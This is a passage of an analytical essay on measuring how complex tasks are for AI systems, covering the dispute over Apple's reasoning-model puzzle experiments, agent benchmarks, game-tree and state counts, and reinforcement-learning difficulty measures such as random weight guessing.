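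Defenders of the term "AI-complete" can reply that only restricted versions of these problems have been solved, as Sven Groppe and Sarika Jain argued in 2024. Driving anywhere a person could, in any weather, is certainly a larger task than driving in a mapped part of one city. But if every success counts as a restricted version, the label has no predictive value. A better argument for the term is that one language model can now translate, describe a picture and write a program, so some of these abilities did arrive together. Even so, "AI-complete" has no degrees, so a team could not use it to rank two streets or two translation jobs.

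### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, a dispute began over whether the amount of computation a puzzle requires predicts when AI models fail. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, tested *reasoning models*, which are language models that write out their reasoning at length before they answer. It used four puzzles of adjustable size, and most of the dispute has been about two of them.

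The *Tower of Hanoi* has three pegs and *n* discs of different sizes, stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To do this, the player must move the top *n* − 1 discs to the spare peg, move the largest disc to the target peg, and then move the others on top of it. If *M*(*n*) is the number of moves needed, *M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1, which gives 2ⁿ − 1. Those three steps, applied recursively to each smaller stack, are also the complete method.

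In *River Crossing*, *N* actors and their *N* agents have to cross a river in a boat that holds *k* people. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Three pairs with a boat for two can cross in 11 trips. The solver has to search for the right sequence, because 12 of the 21 possible first boatloads immediately break the rule. But the search is small, because each of the six people and the boat can be on either bank, which gives at most 2⁷ = 128 arrangements.

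The other puzzles were Checker Jumping, in which two rows of counters swap places by sliding and jumping, and Blocks World, in which the player restacks blocks. Shojaee and colleagues measured each puzzle's complexity by its "compositional depth", the fewest moves needed to solve it. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 alongside versions that don't write out long reasoning. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini, but only for accuracy. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move counted as failure.

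On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better at medium sizes, and at larger sizes both solved none. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs, which take 127 and 255 moves. Near that point they also wrote less working, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the three-step method in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues report the same for Checker Jumping, but the method they supplied there was a trial-and-error search, so the model still had to find the solution.

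Within each puzzle, success fell as the number of moves rose, but a puzzle that took more moves was not always harder than a different puzzle that took fewer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, going wrong at about the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the training data may have included few of them. They can't check this without access to that data, but they accept that computational complexity alone can't show which of two puzzles will be harder for a model.

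The paper drew wide attention. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, pointed out in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957. Marcus conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight discs.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and argued that the collapse came mainly from the experiment's design. The AI model Claude Opus largely drafted the paper.

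One of his objections is clearly right. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the original experiment included those sizes and counted the models as failing them. The revised version of Apple's paper stops at five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues add that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and puzzles with three to five pairs can be solved, so the mistake invalidates only the results for six or more pairs.

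The objection about output length is weaker. Lawsen estimates that a move takes about 10 tokens, so twelve discs need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen about 82,000. The limit therefore rules out thirteen discs but not eight. (An earlier version of his reply gave a lower figure because it assumed that models rewrite the whole list after every move.) Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and attributes it to models cutting their answers short, quoting one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some failures, but Shojaee and colleagues found that with ten discs, which take 1,023 moves, models typically made their first illegal move within the first hundred or so, which is a mistake rather than a decision to stop early.

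Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They wrote one with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, while writing out all 32,767 moves would take more than 300,000. He says he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model could have memorised it.

The two sides were using different notions of complexity. Shojaee and colleagues counted the moves in the answer. Lawsen looked at the work needed to choose each move, which is tiny for the Tower of Hanoi at any size. His test with the program rewards a short description, which is closer to Kolmogorov complexity. He says Blocks World is the opposite case because it takes few moves but each is harder to choose. Finding the shortest solution there is NP-hard, while finding one close to the shortest takes only linear time. Lawsen quotes a prompt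 that asks for the minimum sequence of moves, but the prompt printed in Apple's revised paper asks only for a sequence that works, and removing the word "minimum" can move the task to a different complexity class.

### How small errors produce a sharp fall

*beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, criticizes Apple's paper for overlooking mundane explanations. One is that a model makes occasional mistakes. If it gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all *L* moves right with probability *p*ᴸ. The table applies this to the Tower of Hanoi.

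| Discs | Moves | Success if 99% of moves are right | Success if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

A constant error rate per move produces what looks like a collapse, because each extra disc doubles the number of moves. Cutting the error rate to a tenth postpones the collapse by only three or four discs. DeepSeek-R1's results roughly fit this pattern. It solved 18.2 per cent of its attempts at eight discs, which corresponds to getting 99.3 per cent of moves right. At that rate it would solve about 3 per cent of attempts at nine discs, where Shojaee and colleagues report its collapse.

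They reject a related explanation, that the failures come from the randomness in how a model picks each token, because DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when it always took the most likely token. But that result shows only that the most likely token is sometimes wrong. They also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but went wrong before the 50th with twelve, which is harder to reconcile with a constant error rate. Its error rate seems to depend on the size of the puzzle as well.

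*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) separates the two effects by keeping the number of discs at ten and varying how many of the opening moves the model has to list. The experimenters shuffled the discs' labels, so that a memorised solution would be useless, and gave the model an exact rule. For move 12, for instance, the model writes 12 in binary as 1100. The last 1 is the third digit from the right, so the model moves the third-smallest disc. Accuracy still collapsed as the list got longer. A long answer is therefore enough to cause failure, even when the puzzle stays the same and the model has the method.

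This also weakens the conclusion of Utsho and colleagues that sudden drops in accuracy are evidence that models rely on brittle shortcuts. They tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles and found that accuracy often dropped by more than half beyond some size. They expect genuine reasoning to decline gradually. But under the formula *p*ᴸ, which their own paper gives, a model that follows the right method with rare slips would also fail suddenly. They also define the threshold as the point where accuracy falls fastest. Any falling curve has such a point, so finding one doesn't show that the fall was sudden.

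### Later tests

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the two disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model, giving it ten attempts at each size. To avoid requiring a long answer, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four discs and often moving back and forth endlessly.

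When the test included only solvable versions of River Crossing, the results were very different from Apple's. Gemini 2.5 Pro easily solved the puzzle with three pairs and a two-person boat, which takes 11 trips and which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed to solve. It also reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare these cases to the hard region in satisfiability, where there are few solutions and one wrong choice can ruin the search.

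The comparison is suggestive, but they stretch it too far. They say larger groups with a boat for three have more solutions, but by their own rule those puzzles have none. The success with 100 pairs also has a simpler explanation. If the boat holds four, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeatedly. Every actor stays with their own agent, so no trip breaks the rule, and 197 trips are enough. This solution is long but needs no search, and it is shorter than the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs.

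Neither the number of moves nor the amount of search alone accounts for all these results. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) proposes that three properties together limit how well a model can learn a puzzle: how fast the solution lengthens, how many moves are available, and how local the effects of each move are. That seems a better starting point than either measure alone. But even this paper gives no single formula for the length of a River Crossing solution, because the length depends on both the number of pairs and the size of the boat.

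Other experiments kept the Tower of Hanoi but changed how the models interacted with it. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to a simulated puzzle that blocked illegal moves and displayed the new position after each legal one. The models no longer had to keep track of the discs, yet their success rates collapsed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They got stuck in loops, repeating moves that had made no progress. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact sizes at which the collapse occurred are unreliable.

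In that experiment the model received the full history of its moves at every step. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model only the current position and asks for one move and the position that follows. MAKER, the system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), divides the puzzle into single moves and has repeated model calls vote on each one. It solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. As with the underwater vehicle, the improvement came from changing the system while the situation stayed the same.

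Letting models write and run code makes a similar difference. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, asked models to reconstruct a logical formula one term at a time. At each step, the model received the terms found so far and a new set of examples, and had to cancel the effect of the known terms to identify the next. A simple algorithm does this in polynomial time. Without tools, the models' chance of finding the next term collapsed as the number of known terms grew, earlier for small models than for leading ones. The collapse did not appear when the models could write and run code.

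Shojaee and colleagues ruled out tools because they wanted to test reasoning rather than get correct answers. That is a fair choice for their question, but a team deciding whether to use a system needs to know how it performs with the tools it will have. Koplow and colleagues could count the steps because they built the problem so that there was only one way to divide it. They argue that the count is ill-defined for an ordinary problem stated in words, because people can divide it in many ways and at different levels of detail.

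## Counting parts, states and steps

People who want a complexity measure usually count something, such as the steps in one solution, the positions a game can reach or the objects in a room, even though an ordinary task has no single correct division into steps. A designer can make these counts easily, and often before any system has run.

### Wood's three kinds of complexity

In 1986 the management researcher Robert Wood published an analysis of work tasks that researchers still use. He wanted to describe a task without describing the person doing it, so he started from the acts and information any worker would need to make the product. He distinguished three kinds of complexity. *Component complexity* rises with the number of distinct acts and pieces of information. *Coordinative complexity* depends on how the acts relate to each other, including their order and timing. *Dynamic complexity*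 comes from changes in the world that alter which acts lead to the product.

Cooking five dishes has more component complexity than cooking one. Getting all five to the table hot adds coordinative complexity, and unsteady gas pressure adds dynamic complexity. A cook can count the steps in the recipes and chart which must come first. Dynamic complexity is harder to measure because it depends on how often the pressure drops, how far, and whether the cook notices in time.

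### From steps to levels of autonomy

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) applied part of this scheme to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by operating software such as a web browser. They gathered 43 benchmarks (sets of test tasks) containing 72,342 tasks. They measured only component complexity, because it is hard to tell from a test task's description how its parts depend on each other or how the surroundings might change.

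The count comes from records of what agents did. A program groups the clicks and keystrokes in a record into small steps that each have a purpose, then groups those into larger steps until the whole run forms a tree. The level of any item in the tree is the number of smallest steps it contains, so one long run supplies tasks at many levels. Opening a menu in an online dictionary is a level 1 task, filling in and checking a tax credit form is level 12, and implementing a reinforcement learning algorithm is level 14.

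An agent's autonomy is then the highest level at which it succeeds often enough. If *SR*(*k*) is its success rate on tasks of level *k*, and *H* is the rate the user requires, then

autonomy = max { *k* : *SR*(*k*) ≥ *H* }

Suppose an agent completes 85 per cent of level 5 tasks, 75 per cent of level 6 tasks and a smaller share at each higher level. If the user requires 80 per cent, the agent's autonomy is 5. Wang and colleagues suggest that users split tasks above the agent's level into smaller ones for it to complete.

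Success fell sharply at higher levels even in software engineering, one of the fields where agents did best. On coding tasks that allowed a fair comparison, agents did better with the OpenHands harness than with SWE-agent, particularly at medium levels. An autonomy level therefore describes a model and harness together, as we would expect from the fifth requirement.

Most fields other than computing, business and office work had few tasks above level 6, so the limits of agents in those fields are unknown. The benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematical jobs, which make up 7.6 per cent of US employment. The researchers estimate that 88 per cent of management work is digital, but only 1.4 per cent of the test tasks they matched to occupations involve management, and 0.3 per cent involve legal work.

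The step count behind each level comes from a run, so a team can't compute it for a new task until an agent has tried the task, and an agent that wanders will add steps. One of the level 8 examples is an *attempt* to find instructions in a software project's introductory notes, while writing the functions that load and prepare a set of training data is only level 4. Most programmers would rate the second task higher, and the agent probably searched for a long time in the first. Wang and colleagues argue that grouping the clicks removes most such accidents, but grouping can't remove a long search made up of many purposeful steps.

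They also tested whether tasks at each level are more complex than tasks one level down. A language model compared pairs of task descriptions and agreed with the levels 82.6 per cent of the time; guessing would give 50 per cent. However, they defined "more complex" as having more steps when a person plans the task in their head, so the test compares one count of steps with another and does not measure whether higher-level tasks are harder.

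The formula for autonomy also works properly only if success falls steadily as the level rises. It uses the highest level the agent passes, even if the agent fails a lower one. Agents could show this pattern in practice, because they struggled with finding information and coordinating with others "particularly for simpler tasks". A user who trusted such an agent with every task up to its autonomy level would find that it failed some of the easier ones.

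### SAIL-ON and the size of a game

DARPA's Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) programme needed to compare situations that had almost nothing in common. Some of its research teams built systems meant to notice and adapt to unexpected changes. Others built test domains and inserted the changes, which the programme sorted into eight kinds, including new objects, agents, rules, goals and events. Suppose one system copes with a new rule in Monopoly and another fails when gravity changes in a simulated balancing task. Judging which system did better requires knowing how complex the two domains were and how hard the changes were to handle.

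Doctor and colleagues proposed three measures for this purpose in 2023. *Dimensionality* is the size of the space of possibilities, *sparsity* is how thinly successful strategies or useful information are spread through that space, and *diversity* is how varied its contents are.

For games, they took dimensionality from two counts that game researchers already used. *State-space complexity* is the number of positions that players can reach from the start. *Game-tree complexity* is roughly the number of different ways a game can go. If a player has *b* possible moves on average and a typical game lasts *d* moves, this number is about *b*ᵈ. Both counts are enormous for most games, so researchers give their base-10 logarithms. A difference of 1 then means ten times as many possibilities.

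Tic-tac-toe has nine squares, each of which can hold an X, an O or nothing, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions. The players take turns, which rules out all but about 6,000 of these and gives a state-space complexity of 3.8. There are nine choices for the first move, eight for the second and so on, which makes 9! = 362,880 ways to fill the board and a game-tree complexity of 5.6. Doctor and colleagues give the two complexities as 3 and 5 because they drop the decimals, although they say they round up.

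The table gives their game-tree figures for five tasks. Qubic is tic-tac-toe on a 4 × 4 × 4 grid. In the pole tasks, a system pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. The pogo stick task takes place in a modified version of the video game Minecraft, where the system has to gather materials, trade and craft parts.

| Task | Possibilities counted | Game-tree complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 9! | 5 |
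| Qubic | 64!/44!, for a 20-move game | 34 |
| Balancing a pole in two dimensions | 2 actions at each of 100 time steps | 30 |
| Balancing a pole in three dimensions | 4 actions at each of 100 time steps | 60 |
| Making a pogo stick | 43 actions at each of 500 steps | 817 |

The numbers seem to rank pairs of similar tasks correctly. Qubic is harder than tic-tac-toe, and a pole that can fall in any direction is harder to balance than one that can fall only left or right. But the numbers are meant for comparing tasks across domains, and in those comparisons they depend heavily on choices that have nothing to do with the tasks.

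### Cutting time more finely

Board games come in moves, but a falling pole does not. To count possibilities, someone has to divide time into steps and assume that the system chooses one action at each. With two actions and up to 100 steps, the number of possible sequences is

2 + 2² + … + 2¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰¹ − 2 ≈ 10^30.4

If the simulator divides the same period into 200 steps, the cart, the pole and gravity stay the same, and the system can correct its pushes twice as often, which can only help it. Yet the number of sequences rises to 2²⁰¹ − 2, or about 10^60.5, and the complexity goes from 30 to 60, the same as for the three-dimensional task with 100 steps. Doctor and colleagues use 100 steps in this calculation, but when they calculate sparsity they define success as keeping the pole up for 200.

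The usual estimate for chess is about 10^123 possible sequences of moves, from 35 possible moves at each of 80 turns. Pole balancing, with two possible pushes at each step, reaches that number after about 410 steps, or a little over eight seconds in the standard simulation. Yet a very simple program can balance the pole by adding up four readings with fixed weights and pushing left or right according to the sign of the sum. The number of sequences grows just as fast whether each choice is critical or the next push can undo it.

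State counts have a similar problem. Doctor and colleagues divide the cart's position and the pole's angle into 100 values each, and the two speeds into 10 each, which makes a million states and a complexity of 6. Using 1,000 values each for position and angle would raise the complexity to 8. They acknowledge that the choice is somewhat arbitrary, and suggest using enough values to distinguish the states that matter for balancing. This is sensible, but it requires knowing which states matter, which the underwater vehicle's developers learned only at sea.

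The pogo stick figure also depends on the systems. It is based on 500 steps, the number that successful systems typically took, so the complexity would fall by half if better systems took 250. The list of 43 actions also leaves out a command that teleports the system to any of up to 1,292 places. Including it would raise the complexity to about 1,563 for a run of the same length, even though a system that can jump straight to a tree presumably has an easier job.

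Doctor and colleagues count 12 possibilities per turn in Monopoly and 120 turns per game, which implies a game-tree complexity of about 130, higher than that of chess. But nearly all of those possibilities are dice totals, which no player can choose, however skilled, so a large part of the game is luck.

### Sparsity and diversity

For sparsity, Doctor and colleagues chose the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth. If *N* values run from the smallest, *c*₁, to the largest, and *C* is their total, then

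*S* = 1 − 2 Σ (*c*ₖ / *C*) · (*N* − *k* + ½) / *N*

Four equal values give an index of 0. If three of the four are zero, the index is 0.75, which is the maximum for four values. The maximum gets closer to 1 as the number of values grows. In a photograph, a high index would mean that most of the brightness is in a few pixels.

The Gini index needs a list of values, which many tasks don't have. For pole balancing, Doctor and colleagues therefore also estimated the share of possible action sequences that keep the pole up, which was 0.117 in two dimensions and 0.054 in three. This share is useful because it is close to the success rate of a system that pushes at random. Unlike the Gini index, it is lower for sparser tasks, since their own definition makes a task sparser when success is rarer, yet they describe the three-dimensional task as less sparse. For the pogo stick, they calculated the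 share only for a much simpler task, in which the system walks 12 steps to a tree and chops it. Of the 43¹³ possible sequences of 13 actions, 792 succeed, or about 5 in 10¹⁹. A person who can see the tree walks over to it, so a tiny share of successful sequences doesn't make a task hard for a system that has some idea where to go.

Diversity is Shannon's entropy divided by its maximum, log₂ *N* for *N* possible outcomes, so that it always lies between 0 and 1. Doctor and colleagues hold that diversity is greatest when this value is near 0.5. They apply it to a different distribution in each domain:

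- In tic-tac-toe, the distribution is the number of distinct positions after each move, and the value is 0.40.
- For the pogo stick task, it is the amount of information needed to describe each object, and the value is 0.87.
- In Monopoly, it is each player's chance of winning, and the value is 1 when the players are evenly matched.
- For image collections, it is the brightness of the pixels. The value is about 0.09 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 0.93 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

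A high value therefore describes different things in Monopoly and in CIFAR-10. Doctor and colleagues take it as a sign of high complexity in Monopoly and of low diversity in CIFAR-10. They rate both image collections low on diversity because both values are far from 0.5, with the digits below it and the CIFAR-10 photographs above. But a simple linear classifier gets about 92 per cent of the digits right and only about 40 per cent of the photographs.

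### Whether the measures predict performance

Doctor and colleagues did not test whether any of the three measures predicts how well systems perform. The closest they came was the test in which raising gravity from 9.8 to 250 metres per second squared halved a learning system's performance. The share of successful sequences barely changed, from 0.117 to 0.112, and the total entropy of the readings fell from 20.6 to 17.6, which would, if anything, suggest a slightly simpler task. Dimensionality could not have changed, because the numbers of actions, steps and states were the same.

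One comparison under one learning method is weak evidence against the measures, which Doctor and colleagues presented as an early attempt. They also cite a 2014 study with a better result, in which Robert Remus and Dominique Ziegelmayer measured the complexity of text collections by how rare and varied their words were. A standard classifier did worse on the more complex collections. All the domains in that study were text, and the task was the same throughout.

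By 2026, researchers who build test environments for AI agents still had no shared measure of complexity. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such environments, finds established methods for checking that an environment works correctly, but describes the study of environments' complexity as preliminary.

### A different count for each test

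The surveyed projects count interaction steps, tools, calls to other software, items the environment tracks, or lines of code. AutoForge builds tasks from graphs that show which tools need another tool's output. These dependencies come close to Wood's coordinative complexity. OSWorld-MCP counts rounds of tool use. NL2Plan sorts problems into short, medium and long by the expected length of the best plan.

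Some of these counts describe the software rather than the situation. The survey by Li and colleagues includes WebDreamer, in which a system predicts what a web page will do before clicking, and treats the number of steps it looks ahead as a way of adjusting complexity. But a shopping site is the same whether the system looks one step ahead or three. The survey also defines complexity as whether an environment has "appropriate difficulty", whereas a measure that predicts difficulty from complexity would have to define the two separately.

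Zhan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, divided simulated household tasks into basic and complex scenes. Complex scenes have larger layouts, more interaction between objects and longer plans. They also varied how much the surroundings changed. In static scenes, only the system's own actions changed anything. In open-ended scenes, tasks arrived in a stream, and objects with new uses or new dependencies appeared along the way. They compared SCOPE, their own system, with three others on VirtualHome, a household simulator. All four used the same AI model, GPT-4o.

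| System | Basic, static | Complex, static | Basic, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| VILA | 55.4% | 45.2% | 47.8% |
| ISR-LLM | 65.8% | 62.3% | 58.1% |
| NESYC | 90.1% | 84.3% | 56.3% |
| SCOPE | 88.2% | 86.5% | 87.6% |

All four systems succeeded less often in the complex scenes. But NESYC's success rate fell by about 6 percentage points with the larger scene and about 34 with the open-ended stream. NESYC gives a formal description of the home to a planning program that searches it exactly. This works very well while the description is complete, but badly once an object turns up with a use that isn't in it. SCOPE revises its description when an action fails, and its success rate in the basic scenes barely fell with the open-ended stream. VILA relies on the AI model alone to plan, and its success rate fell slightly more with the larger scene than with the open-ended stream.

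Counting objects or plan steps would therefore have revealed little of the difficulty NESYC faced. Most of that difficulty came from what Wood called dynamic complexity, one of the two kinds that Wang and colleagues left out because they considered them too hard to estimate. Zhan and colleagues designed both SCOPE and the scenes, so SCOPE's lead should be treated with some caution, but the fall in NESYC's results doesn't depend on that lead.

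### Counting look-alikes on a website

Counts do better when the tasks are closely related. Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, built ten websites, including shops, mail and housing listings, and wrote a program that generated 1,800 tasks for them. Many tasks ask the agent to find one item that meets several conditions, such as a bag under a certain price from a certain seller. The program places exactly one correct item on the site and can add distractors that look the same in the search results, so the agent has to open the items' pages to find the detail that differs.

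The researchers measured how often the last item an agent opened before acting was the correct one. This success rate fell for all six agents each time the number of distractors rose, from one to two and from two to three. With three distractors, the two strongest agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, kept about 90 per cent of their one-distractor success rate. The other four lost between 26 and 49 per cent of theirs. The researchers left tasks with no distractors out of the trend because those name the item directly and are a different kind of problem.

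The count probably works here because it measures something the task requires. An agent that picks at random among items that look the same is right half the time with one distractor and a quarter of the time with three, so its success rate falls by half. An agent that opens every page and reads it carefully loses very little. The six agents all fall between these extremes, and the worst loses almost as much as one that guesses. The weak agents may have been guessing, but the results don't prove it, since they could also have opened the right pages and misread them.

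Chung and colleagues also counted the fewest steps needed to complete each task. Success generally fell as this number rose, but less regularly, and the two strongest agents stayed successful on longer tasks than the others did. The number of distractors predicts success better, although distractors are only a small part of what is on the page.

The number of distractors meets the second, fourth and fifth requirements within this family of tasks. The designers know it in advance, failures rise with it, and the researchers say which agents they tested. But it can't be used to predict the failure rate of a seventh agent, because the same two extra distractors cut one agent's successes by a tenth and another's by nearly half. The number is also known only because the designers added the distractors themselves. On a real shopping site, somebody would have to find all the items that resemble the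 right one, which is most of the agent's job.

### A profile in place of a number

David Poole and Alan Mackworth don't add the parts together. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, they list what they call dimensions of complexity, each with a few possible values. The third edition, from 2023, has ten. Some describe the situation:

- whether the system can observe the full state of the world or only part of it;
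- whether its actions have certain or uncertain effects;
- whether it acts alone, against an adversary or among several other agents;
- how far ahead it has to plan;
- whether it has to satisfy a simple goal or weigh competing preferences.

Others describe the system, including whether it learns or starts with all the knowledge it needs, and whether it must act before it can work out the best action.

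A large state count can mislead because a program can represent the world as a set of features, or as objects with relations between them, instead of as a list of states. Thirty true-or-false features define more than a billion states, but a program that reasons about the features only has to keep track of thirty things. A state count measures the burden on a program that lists states one by one, and few useful programs do that.

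A profile also separates things that a total would combine. On Poole and Mackworth's list, the underwater vehicle's move from simulator to sea is a change from full to partial observation, which anyone could have noted before the launch. The household results also support using a profile, because NESYC and VILA were sensitive to different things, so no single ranking of the scenes would have been right for both.

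Many situations can't be ranked once complexity has several dimensions. Chess has an adversary but is fully observable, while driving on an empty country road involves no adversary but is only partially observable. Neither is more complex on every dimension, and Poole and Mackworth give no weights for comparing one dimension with another. They also warn that the dimensions interact, so two changes that are each harmless alone may be harmful together.

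A team can use the list without ranking anything. It can profile each setting where its system has worked, profile the new setting, and look for values that appear only in the new profile. This is a more detailed version of the comparison that Aha's table allows, and it shows where the team has no evidence from past settings. It doesn't show how much performance will suffer, and it can miss a change entirely. For example, the pole under normal gravity and the pole under gravity 25 times stronger have the same profile on all ten dimensions.

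## How hard an environment is for a learning agent

Neither the counts nor the ten-part profile showed that stronger gravity had made the pole harder to balance. Researchers in *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, have tried to measure how hard an environment is to learn. They usually describe a situation as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of:

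- a set of states, such as every combination of the cart's position, the pole's angle and their speeds;
- a set of actions, such as pushing left or right;
- the probability *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′;
- a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), such as one point for each step the pole stays up;
- a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

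"Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an *episode* is one attempt at the task. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

### No free lunch

How hard an environment is to learn depends on the learner, and Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved an extreme version of this. They considered algorithms that search for a good option by examining options one at a time and seeing the value of each. For any two such algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂,

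Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂)

where *f* is a problem (an assignment of values to options), *d* is the list of values the algorithm sees in its first *m* looks, and the sum runs over every possible problem. If all problems count equally, every algorithm therefore does equally well on average, including one that picks at random.

Suppose three closed boxes in a row each hold a prize or nothing, which allows eight arrangements. One searcher always opens the leftmost box first, and another always opens the rightmost first. If prizes always fill the row from the right, only four arrangements are possible, with none, one, two or three prizes. The searcher who starts on the right finds a prize on the first try in three of them, and the one who starts on the left in only one. In the other four arrangements these results are reversed, so over all eight each searcher succeeds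 half the time. The boxes can stand for policies and the prizes for high rewards. We can't say how hard a row is without specifying the searcher and the arrangements that may occur.

A measure of learning difficulty must therefore specify a range of environments as well as the systems it applies to, which the fifth requirement covers. The theorems also affect how a team chooses software. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) points out that picking the candidate that did worst in testing works as well as picking the one that did best, unless the team assumes something about how the candidates relate to future problems. He writes that nobody has formalised that assumption.

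Wolpert and Macready accept that the problems people face in practice are not all equally likely. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint describe a sharper version of the theorem. For a finite set of equally likely problems, all algorithms tie only if the set contains every rearrangement of each problem in it. Of the 255 non-empty sets of arrangements of the three boxes, only 15 qualify, and the share shrinks rapidly as boxes are added. This may not mean that real problems almost certainly escape the theorem, though. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) objects to a similar argument about probability distributions, because the distribution of real problems isn't picked at random from all the possible ones.

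Wolpert has defended the equal weighting by averaging over all the ways of weighting problems. The algorithms tie again under this average, so he regards equal weighting as typical. But the average gives equal weight to every *weighting*, which is the same kind of assumption. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) replies that critics should have made Wolpert justify his assumption in the first place.

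Evidence about real data is more useful here than either argument. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to sort examples into categories, then used them to compress the correct labels. This worked for most of their datasets, although it would almost never work if the labels were random. Networks designed for photographs also learned patterns in tables of airline delays. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real datasets share much simple structure, which neural networks tend to favour. Their evidence concerns classification, so it applies to reinforcement learning only by analogy.

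Wolpert and Macready are still right that structure helps only if the algorithm suits it. Their theorems rule out a measure that holds for every learner in every conceivable environment, but they allow one that holds for common learners in the environments people use. They also allow one that weights environments in some other way, such as Legg and Hutter's weighting, which favors environments with short descriptions.

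### Policies chosen at random

One way to avoid favouring any learning algorithm is to do without learning. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, measured tasks in this way:

1. Choose a small neural network that takes the system's readings and outputs an action. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs.
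2. Draw every weight at random from a normal distribution.
3. Run the network for 20 episodes without training it, and record the total reward in each.
4. Do the same for 10,000 networks.
5. Calculate the mean and variance of each network's scores, then plot how many networks reach each mean, the scores in rank order, and the variance against the mean.

On the pole-balancing task, more than 3 per cent of the simplest networks, with weights chosen at random, averaged over 195 points out of 200, enough to count as solving it. A simple weighted sum can balance the pole, sometimes even with random weights, so Oller and colleagues reasonably call the task trivial.

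The plots can also show what kind of difficulty to expect. If the mean score rises smoothly with rank, a learner can probably improve in small steps. A sudden jump suggests that good policies are quite different from mediocre ones, so a learner that improves gradually may get stuck before it reaches the good ones. Oller and colleagues deliberately don't reduce the plots to one number.

The procedure doesn't require anyone to solve the task first, but it needs a simulator. Running it on five simple tasks with three kinds of network took less than 20 hours on one machine. Without a simulator, testing 10,000 random policies 20 times each on an underwater vehicle would require 200,000 uncontrolled trips at sea.

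### Turning the spread of scores into a number

Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, used random policies to calculate two scores. *Policy information capacity*, or PIC, is

PIC = *H*(*R*) − E[*H*(*R* | *θ*)]

where *R* is the total reward in an episode, *θ* stands for the network's weights and *H* is Shannon's entropy. The first term measures how much rewards vary across all networks and episodes. The second measures how much they vary from episode to episode for the same network, averaged over networks. PIC is therefore the amount of information, on average, that the choice of network gives about the reward.

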